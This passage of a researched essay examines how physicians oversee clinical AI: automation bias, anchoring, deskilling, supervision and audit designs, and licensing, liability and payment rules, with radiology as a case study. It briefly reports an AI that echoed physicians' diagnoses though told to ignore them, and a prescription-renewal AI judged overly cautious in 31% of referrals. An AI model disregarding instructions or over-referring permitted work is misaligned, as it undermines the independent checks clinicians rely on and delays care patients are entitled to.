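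Both studies are evidence that AI can make clinicians better, which Emanuel doesn't dispute. Neither tested AI alone, so they can't show that clinicians make AI better. That hardly matters to a clinic choosing between clinicians with and without AI, but it means the Nairobi study can't prove that hybrid care is best.

### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, or distrust of algorithms, and the Nairobi trial gives this some support. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them sound. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these responses were unjustified. If a supervising physician overruled correct plans even half as often as these clinicians disregarded warnings, $f$ would be far above the break-even point of 4.4%.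 However, accepting someone else's plan is easier than admitting that your own is wrong, so the true figure for a supervisor is probably lower.

Overreliance is the opposite failing, and it reduces $c$. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 Pakistani physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians' top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they matched the other group on the three cases without planted errors, they got about 62% right on the three with them.

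That is encouraging for supervision, because it means they avoided more than half of the planted errors. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, because an AI tends to go wrong on hard or misleading cases, which can mislead the physician too.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied real visits with an earlier version of Penda's tool, which gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Reviewers found 115 harmful recommendations, and clinicians did not act on 48 of them (42%). This is close to the 40% in the example above, but it probably overstates how well clinicians were checking the advice. They made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so they must have avoided some harmful advice by ignoring the tool.

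The same clinicians can therefore disregard sound warnings and accept dangerous suggestions. Telling physicians to trust AI more would reduce the first problem and worsen the second. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, and explanations don't reliably provide one. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more when the AI's advice came with explanations. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

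The order of opinions also matters because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring. Everett and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Seeing the AI's opinion first helps only as long as the AI is usually right.

The AI anchored on the physician's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. If Mrs. Doyle's physician types "asthma?" before asking the AI for a second opinion, the AI may repeat her suggestion instead of assessing the case independently. A clinic could avoid this by giving the AI only the facts of the case and letting the physician and the AI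 each finish before either sees the other's answer.

### Losing the skill to supervise

A physician who leaves diagnosis to AI for years may become worse at checking it. The main evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy in Poland, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four centers had begun using AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centers introduced it. Experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

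A fall of six points within months would be alarming if AI caused it, but this observational study cannot establish that it did. Although the centers randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI once they had it, the fall comes from comparing patients before and after AI arrived, and those two groups may have differed in other ways. Critics also pointed out that the centers became much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the period after, including those that used AI, so the endoscopists may have been tired or hurried. The finding justifies a proper trial, but it is not enough to predict what will happen to physicians in general.

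Penda's experience suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the AI's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed about level among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes without being warned. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the software was less likely to flag, and nobody tested them without the software. Still, a tool that corrects people after they commit to an answer is likely to teach them more than one that answers first.

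Physicians may not need some of the skills they lose. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says the technology improved until many complications no longer required open surgery. Supervising AI is different because the safeguard depends on the skill that fades. If the AI is right 90% of the time and $f$ is 2%, review stops raising accuracy once $c$ falls below 18%.

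### Searching for rare errors

Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors argue that employers expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors while also knowing when to overrule it. Myers called this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden," according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. Physicians often can't see why the AI recommends something, and working it out takes extra time. Myers and his co-authors want health systems to track where the AI does well and badly, and to let physicians practice on simulated cases.

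Supervising AI gets harder as the AI gets better. Suppose checking a plan takes two minutes, and the physician costs $4 a minute, as in the invented clinic. The table shows what it costs to catch one error if she always catches 40% of errors.

| AI accuracy | Plans checked per error caught | Physician time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 | 50 minutes | $200 |
| 99% | 250 | 8 hours | $2,000 |
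| 99.9% | 2,500 | 83 hours | $20,000 |

Catching one lethal error may be worth $20,000. But if the supervising physician wrongly changes 2% of correct plans, she adds about 50 errors in those 83 hours. The table also overstates her performance, because few people would stay alert through two weeks of correct answers. She would also have to notice omissions, such as a referral that the AI never placed.

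A clinic could keep physicians alert by mixing planted errors into the plans they review, as airports project images of weapons onto baggage scans. The software would cancel any planted error the physician missed. The clinic could also use the planted errors to measure $c$, and an expert panel could measure $f$ by grading the plans that physicians changed.

To learn whether review helps with real plans, judges would grade each one before and after the physician's changes, without knowing which version was which. If she fixes errors in a share $p_1$ of all plans and adds them in a share $p_2$, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

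$$n = \frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

plans. For the physician who raises accuracy from 90% to 92.2%, that is about 940, which one large clinic could supply in a week or two. For the one who lowers it to 89.5%, it is nearly 27,000.

### Designs without case-by-case review

A clinic can have physicians oversee some of an AI's work rather than all or none of it. It can divide cases by type, have the AI refer cases where its confidence is low, or audit a sample of the AI's decisions afterward.

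Suppose 80% of a clinic's cases are routine, and the AI gets 95% of these right while physicians get 88%. The other 20% are complex, like Mrs. Doyle's, and the AI gets 70% of these right while physicians get 80%. Overall, the AI is right 90% of the time, as in the earlier example.

| Design | Accuracy | Cases a physician sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | None |
| Physician reviews all, wrongly changing 5% of correct plans | 89.5% | All |
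| Physician reviews all, wrongly changing 2% of correct plans | 92.2% | All |
| AI takes routine cases, physicians take complex ones | 92.0% | 20% |
| AI refers the 15% it is least sure of | 93.0% | 15% |

Dividing the cases between the physician and the AI is nearly as accurate as careful review, and the physician sees only a fifth of the cases. The evidence for dividing work is promising but limited. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. In their 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Medicine already has examples, such as breast screening in which AI helps decide how many radiologists look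 at a scan. The main weakness is that cases can be sorted wrongly. If the clinic sends 10% of its complex cases to the AI by mistake, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but those cases may include the man with the tight chest.

Whether referral improves accuracy depends on how well the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. The table assumes that the 15% of cases it refers contain 60 of its 100 errors in every 1,000 cases, and that physicians get 80% of the referred cases right. If it chose the cases at random, accuracy would be 89.5%, compared with 90% if it referred none. The system that Zeltzer and colleagues studied at Cedars-Sinai withheld its advice in about a fifth of cases, so referral is practical. But a model that gives answers when it should be uncertain would refer too few of the cases it is likely to get wrong. Developers can also train an AI to recognize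 what people are good at. Everett and colleagues describe a system for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes that learned where pathologists were weak and when to defer to them.

An audit is meant to find errors that the AI keeps making, but it can't help the patients whose cases it covers, because the AI has already treated them. If an update causes the AI to mishandle 1% of its cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled case. For an error in one case in 1,000, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The auditor can spend half an hour on a case instead of two minutes, and can reach her own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. She also can't make a correct plan worse, because treatment doesn't require her approval.

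The obvious drawback of a periodic audit is delay. An AI that treats 100,000 patients a month and mishandles 1% of them will harm or endanger up to 1,000 before a monthly audit finds the problem. Checking small samples of cases more often would find it sooner, especially if the clinic checked extra cases after every update and from patients who came back unexpectedly. The clinic could then use the results to decide which types of case the AI keeps and which go back to a physician.

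## Licensing, liability and payment for AI that treats patients

A clinic that let AI treat its routine patients and audited only a sample of the AI's decisions would break the law in most of the United States, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than physicians. Nearly all the rules on licensing, medical devices, insurance payment and malpractice were written on the assumption that a person makes the decision.

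### Rules written for human decisions

An AI system that works out which drug a patient needs can't prescribe it without a clinician, because states license people to practice medicine, and prescribing is part of that practice. Physicians earn their licenses by finishing medical school, passing exams and working under supervision, and a state board can question them or revoke their licenses. AI can pass the exams, but state boards have no procedure for licensing it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) discusses a bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off.

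The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats some medical software as a device and clears it for a stated use. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, most for narrow tasks such as reading one kind of scan. A model that interprets blood tests, doses drugs and counsels patients has no single stated use. *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes such a model as more like a practitioner than a device and reports that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI model as of early 2026. Combining many specialties makes an AI system attractive as a substitute for several physicians, but also makes it hard to clear. Federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, but only if the clinician can independently check the basis for the advice, so the exemption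 doesn't cover AI that works alone.

Insurers mostly pay for clinicians' services, and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that they have no category for care delivered without a clinician. Malpractice law has a similar gap. According to NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a patient has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty, breached it (usually through negligence), and thereby injured her. A physician is negligent if the care is worse than a reasonable physician in the same field would have given. Software can't owe a duty, and it is unsettled whether its developer owes one to patients when a clinician acts as the intermediary.

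### Eye screening without a physician

One kind of AI has worked within these rules for years. Mrs. Doyle needs regular eye exams because diabetes can damage the retina. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for this damage in primary care clinics. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. No physician interprets the photographs. The trial that supported the authorization enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly found no such disease in 91% of the others.

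Since 2021 this screening has had its own billing code, which covers staff time, equipment and the software's analysis but no physician work. Medicare pays roughly $40 to $50 per examination. The code pays for care without a clinician, which payment systems generally have no category for, although the clinic still sends the bill. The developer accepts liability for the software's errors and carries malpractice insurance.

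This software could fit under the old rules because it looks for one disease and gives one of two answers. If the FDA required a similar trial for each of the five cognitive tasks in each of 100 common conditions, a general system would need 500 trials.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved program of its kind. Rather than license the AI, the state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

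The contract lets the AI renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, for up to 90 days at a time, if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one. It could perhaps renew Mrs. Doyle's diabetes pills, but it couldn't start the SGLT2 inhibitor or adjust her diuretic. Physicians were to check the first 250 patients. After that, the company would check 10% of cases, and later a random sample.

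Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still reviewing the AI's decisions seven months after the pilot began. Until then, the pilot was hybrid care, although it is often described as autonomous.

The results for the first five months were fairly good. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and referred the other 280 to a physician. Reviewers agreed with about 655 of the 720 and asked for more information on the rest. A second physician approved most of those, leaving about 22 that neither approved. When the AI referred a case to a physician for clinical reasons, reviewers thought it was overly cautious 31% of the time.

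However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the standard was generous, since a renewal counted as correct if either of two physicians approved it. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they wouldn't have known if a patient was taking ibuprofen but hadn't mentioned it. The state has begun an independent review, and in May it also considered whether to require access to the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against the information that clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison, because a busy clinic may renew a drug based on little more than the pharmacy's request.

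The small number of patients is a bigger limitation. Even if physicians found no serious errors in the first 250, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%. Once the company checks only 10% of cases, it would need about 30,000 renewals to be fairly sure of catching an error that occurs once in 1,000.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, saying the board had learned about it only after the launch. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and the two have since formed a working group. The board had reason to complain, because another office had waived rules that the board helps apply.

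### Licensing the AI like a clinician

Utah's promise covers one company and one task. Bressman and colleagues propose a general approach in which regulators would license and supervise AI much as they do human clinicians, with an equivalent for each step of licensing. For example, an AI system might take tests on unpublished cases instead of board exams, work under supervision in a few hospitals instead of completing a residency, and take new tests after every major update.

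Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing clinical AI in *JAMA* in 2026. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) reproduces the opening of their article, in which they ask policymakers to consider the shortage of clinicians and the rise of autonomous AI together. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that they consider licensing especially important for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. Their framework includes a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight.

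Emanuel and Wachter disagree about the physician's future, but they can support the same framework because a license would determine which systems may work alone without settling whether patients do better with them. More systems will qualify if Emanuel is right.

In November 2026, the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). But its governance framework from the previous month also discusses licensure for AI, meaning permission to perform a defined clinical function. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes the framework's principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence." An AI system could then gain authority one function at a time, as nurses and pharmacists have, without being licensed as a physician.

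### The Cicero Institute's model law

The AI Clinical Services Act, a model bill for state legislatures, would license the company that runs the AI. The bill comes from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and both failed. Version 2.1 followed in September.

Under the August version of the Cicero Institute's bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), whether a license is required depends on what the AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is.

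| Condition | AI gives information | AI advises | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | License only if it orders drugs, tests or devices | License |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | License | License |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | License | License | License |

"Advises" includes advice given directly to patients. A chatbot could suggest treatment for Mrs. Doyle's long-standing diabetes without a license, as long as it left the decision to her. It could need a license to advise her about her new breathlessness, because that might count as time-sensitive.

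A company first gets a provisional license, normally for two years. To get a full license, it must show that its AI does at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. The state has 90 days to decide on a complete application. If it misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. Under the August text, this automatic license lasts at most 90 days and ends sooner if the state reaches a decision.

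New restrictions on what licensed AI may do need two-thirds of the votes on a nine-member board, or six votes. Four members are clinicians, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as technology, ethics or health administration. Those four experts could block a safety rule that all the clinicians and the public member supported. The governor appoints all nine members and can remove them at any time.

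Another clause weakens the trial period. The state may limit a new service to certain counties or a maximum number of patients, but these limits don't apply to patients with a physician's referral who have, for example, several chronic conditions. Mrs. Doyle would qualify. She may have the most to gain from a system that covers all three of her diseases, but developers have the least evidence about patients like her.

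The bill also requires companies to keep a copy of each version of their decision logic for two years so auditors can replay a case. It exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's language model, which does the reasoning in many medical chatbots.

A state license wouldn't remove the federal obstacles either. The bill classifies clinical AI as a professional service rather than a device, but it does not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA considered the system an unapproved device, the company could be unable to operate even with a valid state license.

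### States that require a human

Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell their patients, according to an AMA summary of state laws, and personally review the output, according to JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules*. Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws on AI in mental health care. Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) counts six states that require a qualified human to review an insurer's denial before it takes effect.

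California forbids AI systems to imply that a licensed person is providing the care. Licensing boards can act against violations, including by seeking a court injunction (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The rule bars a chatbot from calling itself a doctor, but it doesn't ensure that patients know they are talking to a machine. "Jennifer," the chatbot that a patient mistook for a staff member, might well have complied, since an ordinary first name doesn't imply a license.

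### How to pay for it

If insurers paid a fee for each AI visit, their spending could grow quickly, because an extra visit costs a software company almost nothing. If the fee were $30, having the software check on a million patients once a month would cost insurers $360 million a year, whether or not the patients needed the visits.

To avoid this in state programs, the Cicero bill would make capitation or payment for results the default. Under capitation, the company receives a fixed sum per patient, however many visits the patient has, which removes the incentive to add visits but creates one to do too little. If the fixed sum also had to cover tests, the company would make more money by not ordering Mrs. Doyle's ultrasound. To counter this, the bill would impose a duty of loyalty to the patient, which regulators would enforce partly by auditing referral and prescription patterns. The audits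 would check for steering toward the company's affiliates, so they could easily miss an ultrasound that nobody ordered.

Under the bill, private insurers couldn't refuse to pay for a covered service just because licensed AI delivered it. State programs would have to use their own money until the federal government agreed to contribute. The bill doesn't open Medicare to AI providers, so it would do little for most people Mrs. Doyle's age.

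### Who pays when AI harms a patient

Suppose an AI system recommends too high a dose of a diuretic, Mrs. Doyle's physician approves it, and her kidneys fail. She could sue the physician for accepting the dose, the hospital for choosing or maintaining the system badly, or the developer for making a defective product.

At present, the physician is the easiest party to hold liable when AI makes a mistake. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This gives developers a reason to prefer hybrid care, whether or not it improves accuracy, because they can blame a physician for the decision only if one is involved.

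Contracts can also shift the cost of injuries, as when a hospital agrees in an indemnification clause to cover a developer's losses from lawsuits. Suppose a $2 million software repair would prevent ten injuries that cost $500,000 each. The repair is worthwhile overall, but it saves the developer money only if the developer would otherwise bear more than 40% of the $5 million injury cost. If the contract passes 80% of that cost to hospitals, the developer bears only $1 million and loses less by leaving the fault in place.

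The AMA has addressed both problems. Its October 2026 brief would assign liability according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be liable for design, health systems for how they use the product, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also targets indemnification clauses.

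In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for errors that result from AI they require physicians to use.

The case for this is strongest when a physician cannot check the AI. Bettelheim's examples are a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results and triage software that misjudges a patient before the physician knows about it. Hospitals agree that developers should monitor their systems, because outsiders can't easily see the flaws. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

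The Federation of State Medical Boards published principles that, according to the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, would make the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Law360 that he was surprised by the emphasis on physicians, and suggested that hospitals and developers should bear some of the liability. Martin Hilbert, of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are already holding companies responsible for what their AI does. If he is right, physicians may need less protection than the AMA thinks.

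The AMA's policy is also hard to reconcile with its case for leaving the final decision to physicians, because a physician who is immune from liability whenever she follows the AI has less reason to use her own judgment. The scope of that immunity depends heavily on the words "as intended." A physician who signs forty prescriptions unread would be protected if intended use means only using the software for the right kind of patient, but not if it includes checking each recommendation. Under the first reading, her signature would be of very little value as a check on the AI.

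AI may also change the standard of care for physicians who don't use it. David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), expects this change to come gradually, specialty by specialty. A physician might then be negligent for not consulting AI.

The reasonable-physician standard could be too lenient for AI that works alone. Suppose the AI makes one error for every ten that physicians make, but a cheap update would have prevented that error. Under this standard, the company may owe the patient nothing. In product liability cases, courts often consider instead whether a safer design was feasible, which would give the company a reason to install the update.

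### Can a company be accountable?

Parsons and Rodman argue that accountability can't pass to AI, and the physician Azra Bihorac makes a related objection to the Cicero bill in Nonalgorithmic. A board can discipline a person who holds a medical license and ask them to explain a decision. The bill would license a company, while software made the decisions. The company would have to appoint a medical director, but the director would not automatically be liable for those decisions.

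Patients already depend on licensed companies. For example, physicians act on kidney results from a laboratory without repeating the test. If a badly calibrated machine gives the wrong result, the patient can sue the laboratory, and regulators can shut the laboratory down. Companies can often compensate patients better than individuals can, and one correction to a machine or a program protects every later patient.

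Insurance for AI that treats patients has to increase with the number of patients. The Cicero bill gives $3 million in total coverage as an example. That is $1,000 per patient for a physician with 3,000 patients, but only $3 per patient for AI that treats a million people. The bill directs regulators to consider the number of encounters, so they could require far more.

Compensation doesn't have to depend on finding fault. The United States taxes vaccines to compensate people they injure, and most claimants don't have to prove negligence. A similar fund could cover medical AI. If the AI seriously injured one patient in 20,000 visits and compensation averaged $400,000, the fund would need a levy of $20 per visit. In the hypothetical clinic, handing the physician's work to AI and a nurse saved $60 a visit, so the clinic would still save $40 after paying the levy.

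Discipline is harder to transfer, because a large company may treat fines as a cost of doing business. A state could partly solve this by borrowing a rule from laboratory law. When regulators revoke a laboratory's certificate, the people who owned or operated it generally can't run another for two years. Applying the same rule to an AI provider's executives would give them a personal stake in avoiding discipline.

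A physician's explanation of a decision is the hardest thing to replace. If Mrs. Doyle asks why the dose was so high, her physician can answer, although people's accounts of their own reasoning aren't always reliable. A company could show her the AI's log and how often the AI had made the same mistake. But under the Cicero bill, a company that relied on another firm's language model wouldn't have to preserve the model that produced the dose.

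## Which work remains for physicians, and how many will be needed

Even with a license and insurance, an AI system can't press on a patient's shin to check for swelling. The number of physicians needed will depend partly on how much of their work is physical and partly on how much more care people seek once the rest of the work gets faster.

### Physical work

Much of a physical examination requires a person in the room, but not necessarily a physician. A nurse could press Mrs. Doyle's shin and report the dent, and an electronic stethoscope could send the sound of her lungs to a remote AI. Eye screening for diabetes already works this way. Examining a painful abdomen is harder to delegate, because the examiner decides where to press next based on what she has just felt. Devices also need people to operate them, and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the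 San Francisco Bay Area's shortage of imaging staff at 600.

In surgery, endoscopy, childbirth and emergencies, clinicians often have to change the plan halfway through. An endoscopist who finds a polyp usually removes it on the spot, and an obstetrician whose patient starts to bleed has minutes to act. Robots can't yet take over this work. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that surgeons still control the operations in hospitals.

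The most independent robots are still experimental. SRT-H, from Johns Hopkins University, carried out steps of a gallbladder removal without human help on eight organs, succeeding each time, according to the abstract that MedicalBrief reproduces. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%. The organs also came from dead pigs, which don't bleed or breathe, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) describes a robot that performed several surgical tasks automatically in live animals, though these were only parts of operations.

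In July 2026, researchers in California reported that surgeons had removed gallbladders from live animals by steering humanoid robots remotely. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) identifies the animals as pigs. According to UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, the robots needed recalibrating several times, so the operations took much longer than with existing surgical robots. The humanoid robots weigh 60 pounds each, compared with about 1,800 for a standard system, so they could work in places that have no room for one. That would bring surgery to more towns, but it wouldn't save surgeons any time, because each robot still needs a surgeon to steer it.

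*State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025*, from HRSA, the federal agency that tracks the health workforce, counts 990,869 active physicians. About 18% work in surgical specialties, including obstetrics. Adding anesthesiology, emergency medicine and gastroenterology brings the share in mainly procedural fields to about 30%. That share is only a rough guide to how much of physicians' work is physical, because surgeons spend part of their week deciding whom to operate on, and some cardiologists not counted in the 30% spend most of theirs doing procedures.

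### Radiology after Hinton's forecast

Radiology looked like the easiest specialty to automate because radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, which are digital and full of patterns. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten years, or until 2026, but that "we've got plenty of radiologists already," as quoted by Inside Story.

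The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% over the past decade, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, a fifth of them for more than 60 days. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that average pay reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a later figure of $571,000. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same decade, so inflation accounts for much of the increase.

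AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton now says he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, argues that even if Hinton's prediction had come true on schedule, his advice would have been sound only if radiologists did little besides read images, physicians didn't order many more scans, and hospitals could use AI without a radiologist.

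Radiologists do more than interpret images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent only 36% of their time on interpretation and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other physicians and teaching. But the study is old, and a reader replied to Mousa that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. Hands-on procedures can't explain why hospitals keep most radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports that half of radiologists did no such procedures in 2023, up from a third in 2008.

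Demand has also grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. Mousa says no radiologists were laid off. Imaging per insured patient in the United States rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, partly because faster results made scans more useful. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to AI that makes imaging cheaper and faster, although an aging population would have needed more scans anyway.

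Rules on payment and liability protect radiologists as well. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes his claim and disputes it.

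Payment can lead clinics to adopt even a tool that doesn't work. From 2001, Medicare paid radiologists extra to use an early kind of detection software on mammograms, and by 2010 they used it on about 74% of mammograms. Clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer, and Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that payment still determines which imaging AI spreads, and that hospitals buy it to increase capacity rather than to replace radiologists.

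The remaining explanation is that AI isn't good enough. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check which alerts are false.

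This seems to conflict with Arvind Narayanan's remark, quoted by Willison, that employment grew although he knew of no task at which radiologists still beat AI. Both could be right, because AI may outperform radiologists at every task researchers have defined and tested, while the products hospitals can buy cover only a fraction of the scans hospitals perform. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but a minority of imaging.

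Radiology therefore shows that AI can do well on tests without quickly eliminating jobs, but it doesn't show which obstacle matters most. Medicare could find out by paying for chest X-rays read by AI alone in a few randomly chosen regions. If hospitals there soon hired fewer radiologists than hospitals elsewhere, that would show the rules had been protecting those jobs. If hiring didn't change, the other explanations would be more likely.

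### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that newer AI can save radiologists' time comes from breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either the usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

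Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The rest were "interval" cancers, which appeared after a screening but before the next one. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could be due to chance.

The counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) give some reason for caution about the higher detection rate. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it (338 against 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). The next screening would probably have caught many of the other 65, so finding them earlier may have helped, but some may never have caused any trouble. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two groups.

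Interim results from the Swedish trial showed 44% less reading work, a drop from the usual two readings per mammogram to about 1.1 with AI. The reduction can't exceed 50% as long as a radiologist reads every mammogram, so the Swedish system is already close to the limit for hybrid care. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. Gommers says in a statement reproduced by ecancer that the results don't support replacing professionals. This is correct, because AI never read a mammogram alone in the trial.

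### What physicians use AI for

Most physicians who use AI don't use it for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported using at least one AI tool. The usually quoted figure of 81% also includes the 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice had.

| Use | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 39% |
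| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% |
| Documenting visits and billing | 28% |
| Summarizing charts | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients | 19% |
| Translation | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% |

Diagnostic use was up from 12% in 2024. Physicians therefore have much more experience using AI for clerical work and looking up information than with AI that reaches a different clinical conclusion from theirs. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* summarizes a separate survey in which no physician thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. The survey shows what physicians would accept, but most of them have little experience from which to judge how well AI would manage those decisions alone.

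### How many physicians a specialty needs

Suppose a specialty has $V$ visits a year, each visit takes $t$ hours of a physician's time, and each physician works $H$ hours a year. The number of physicians it needs is

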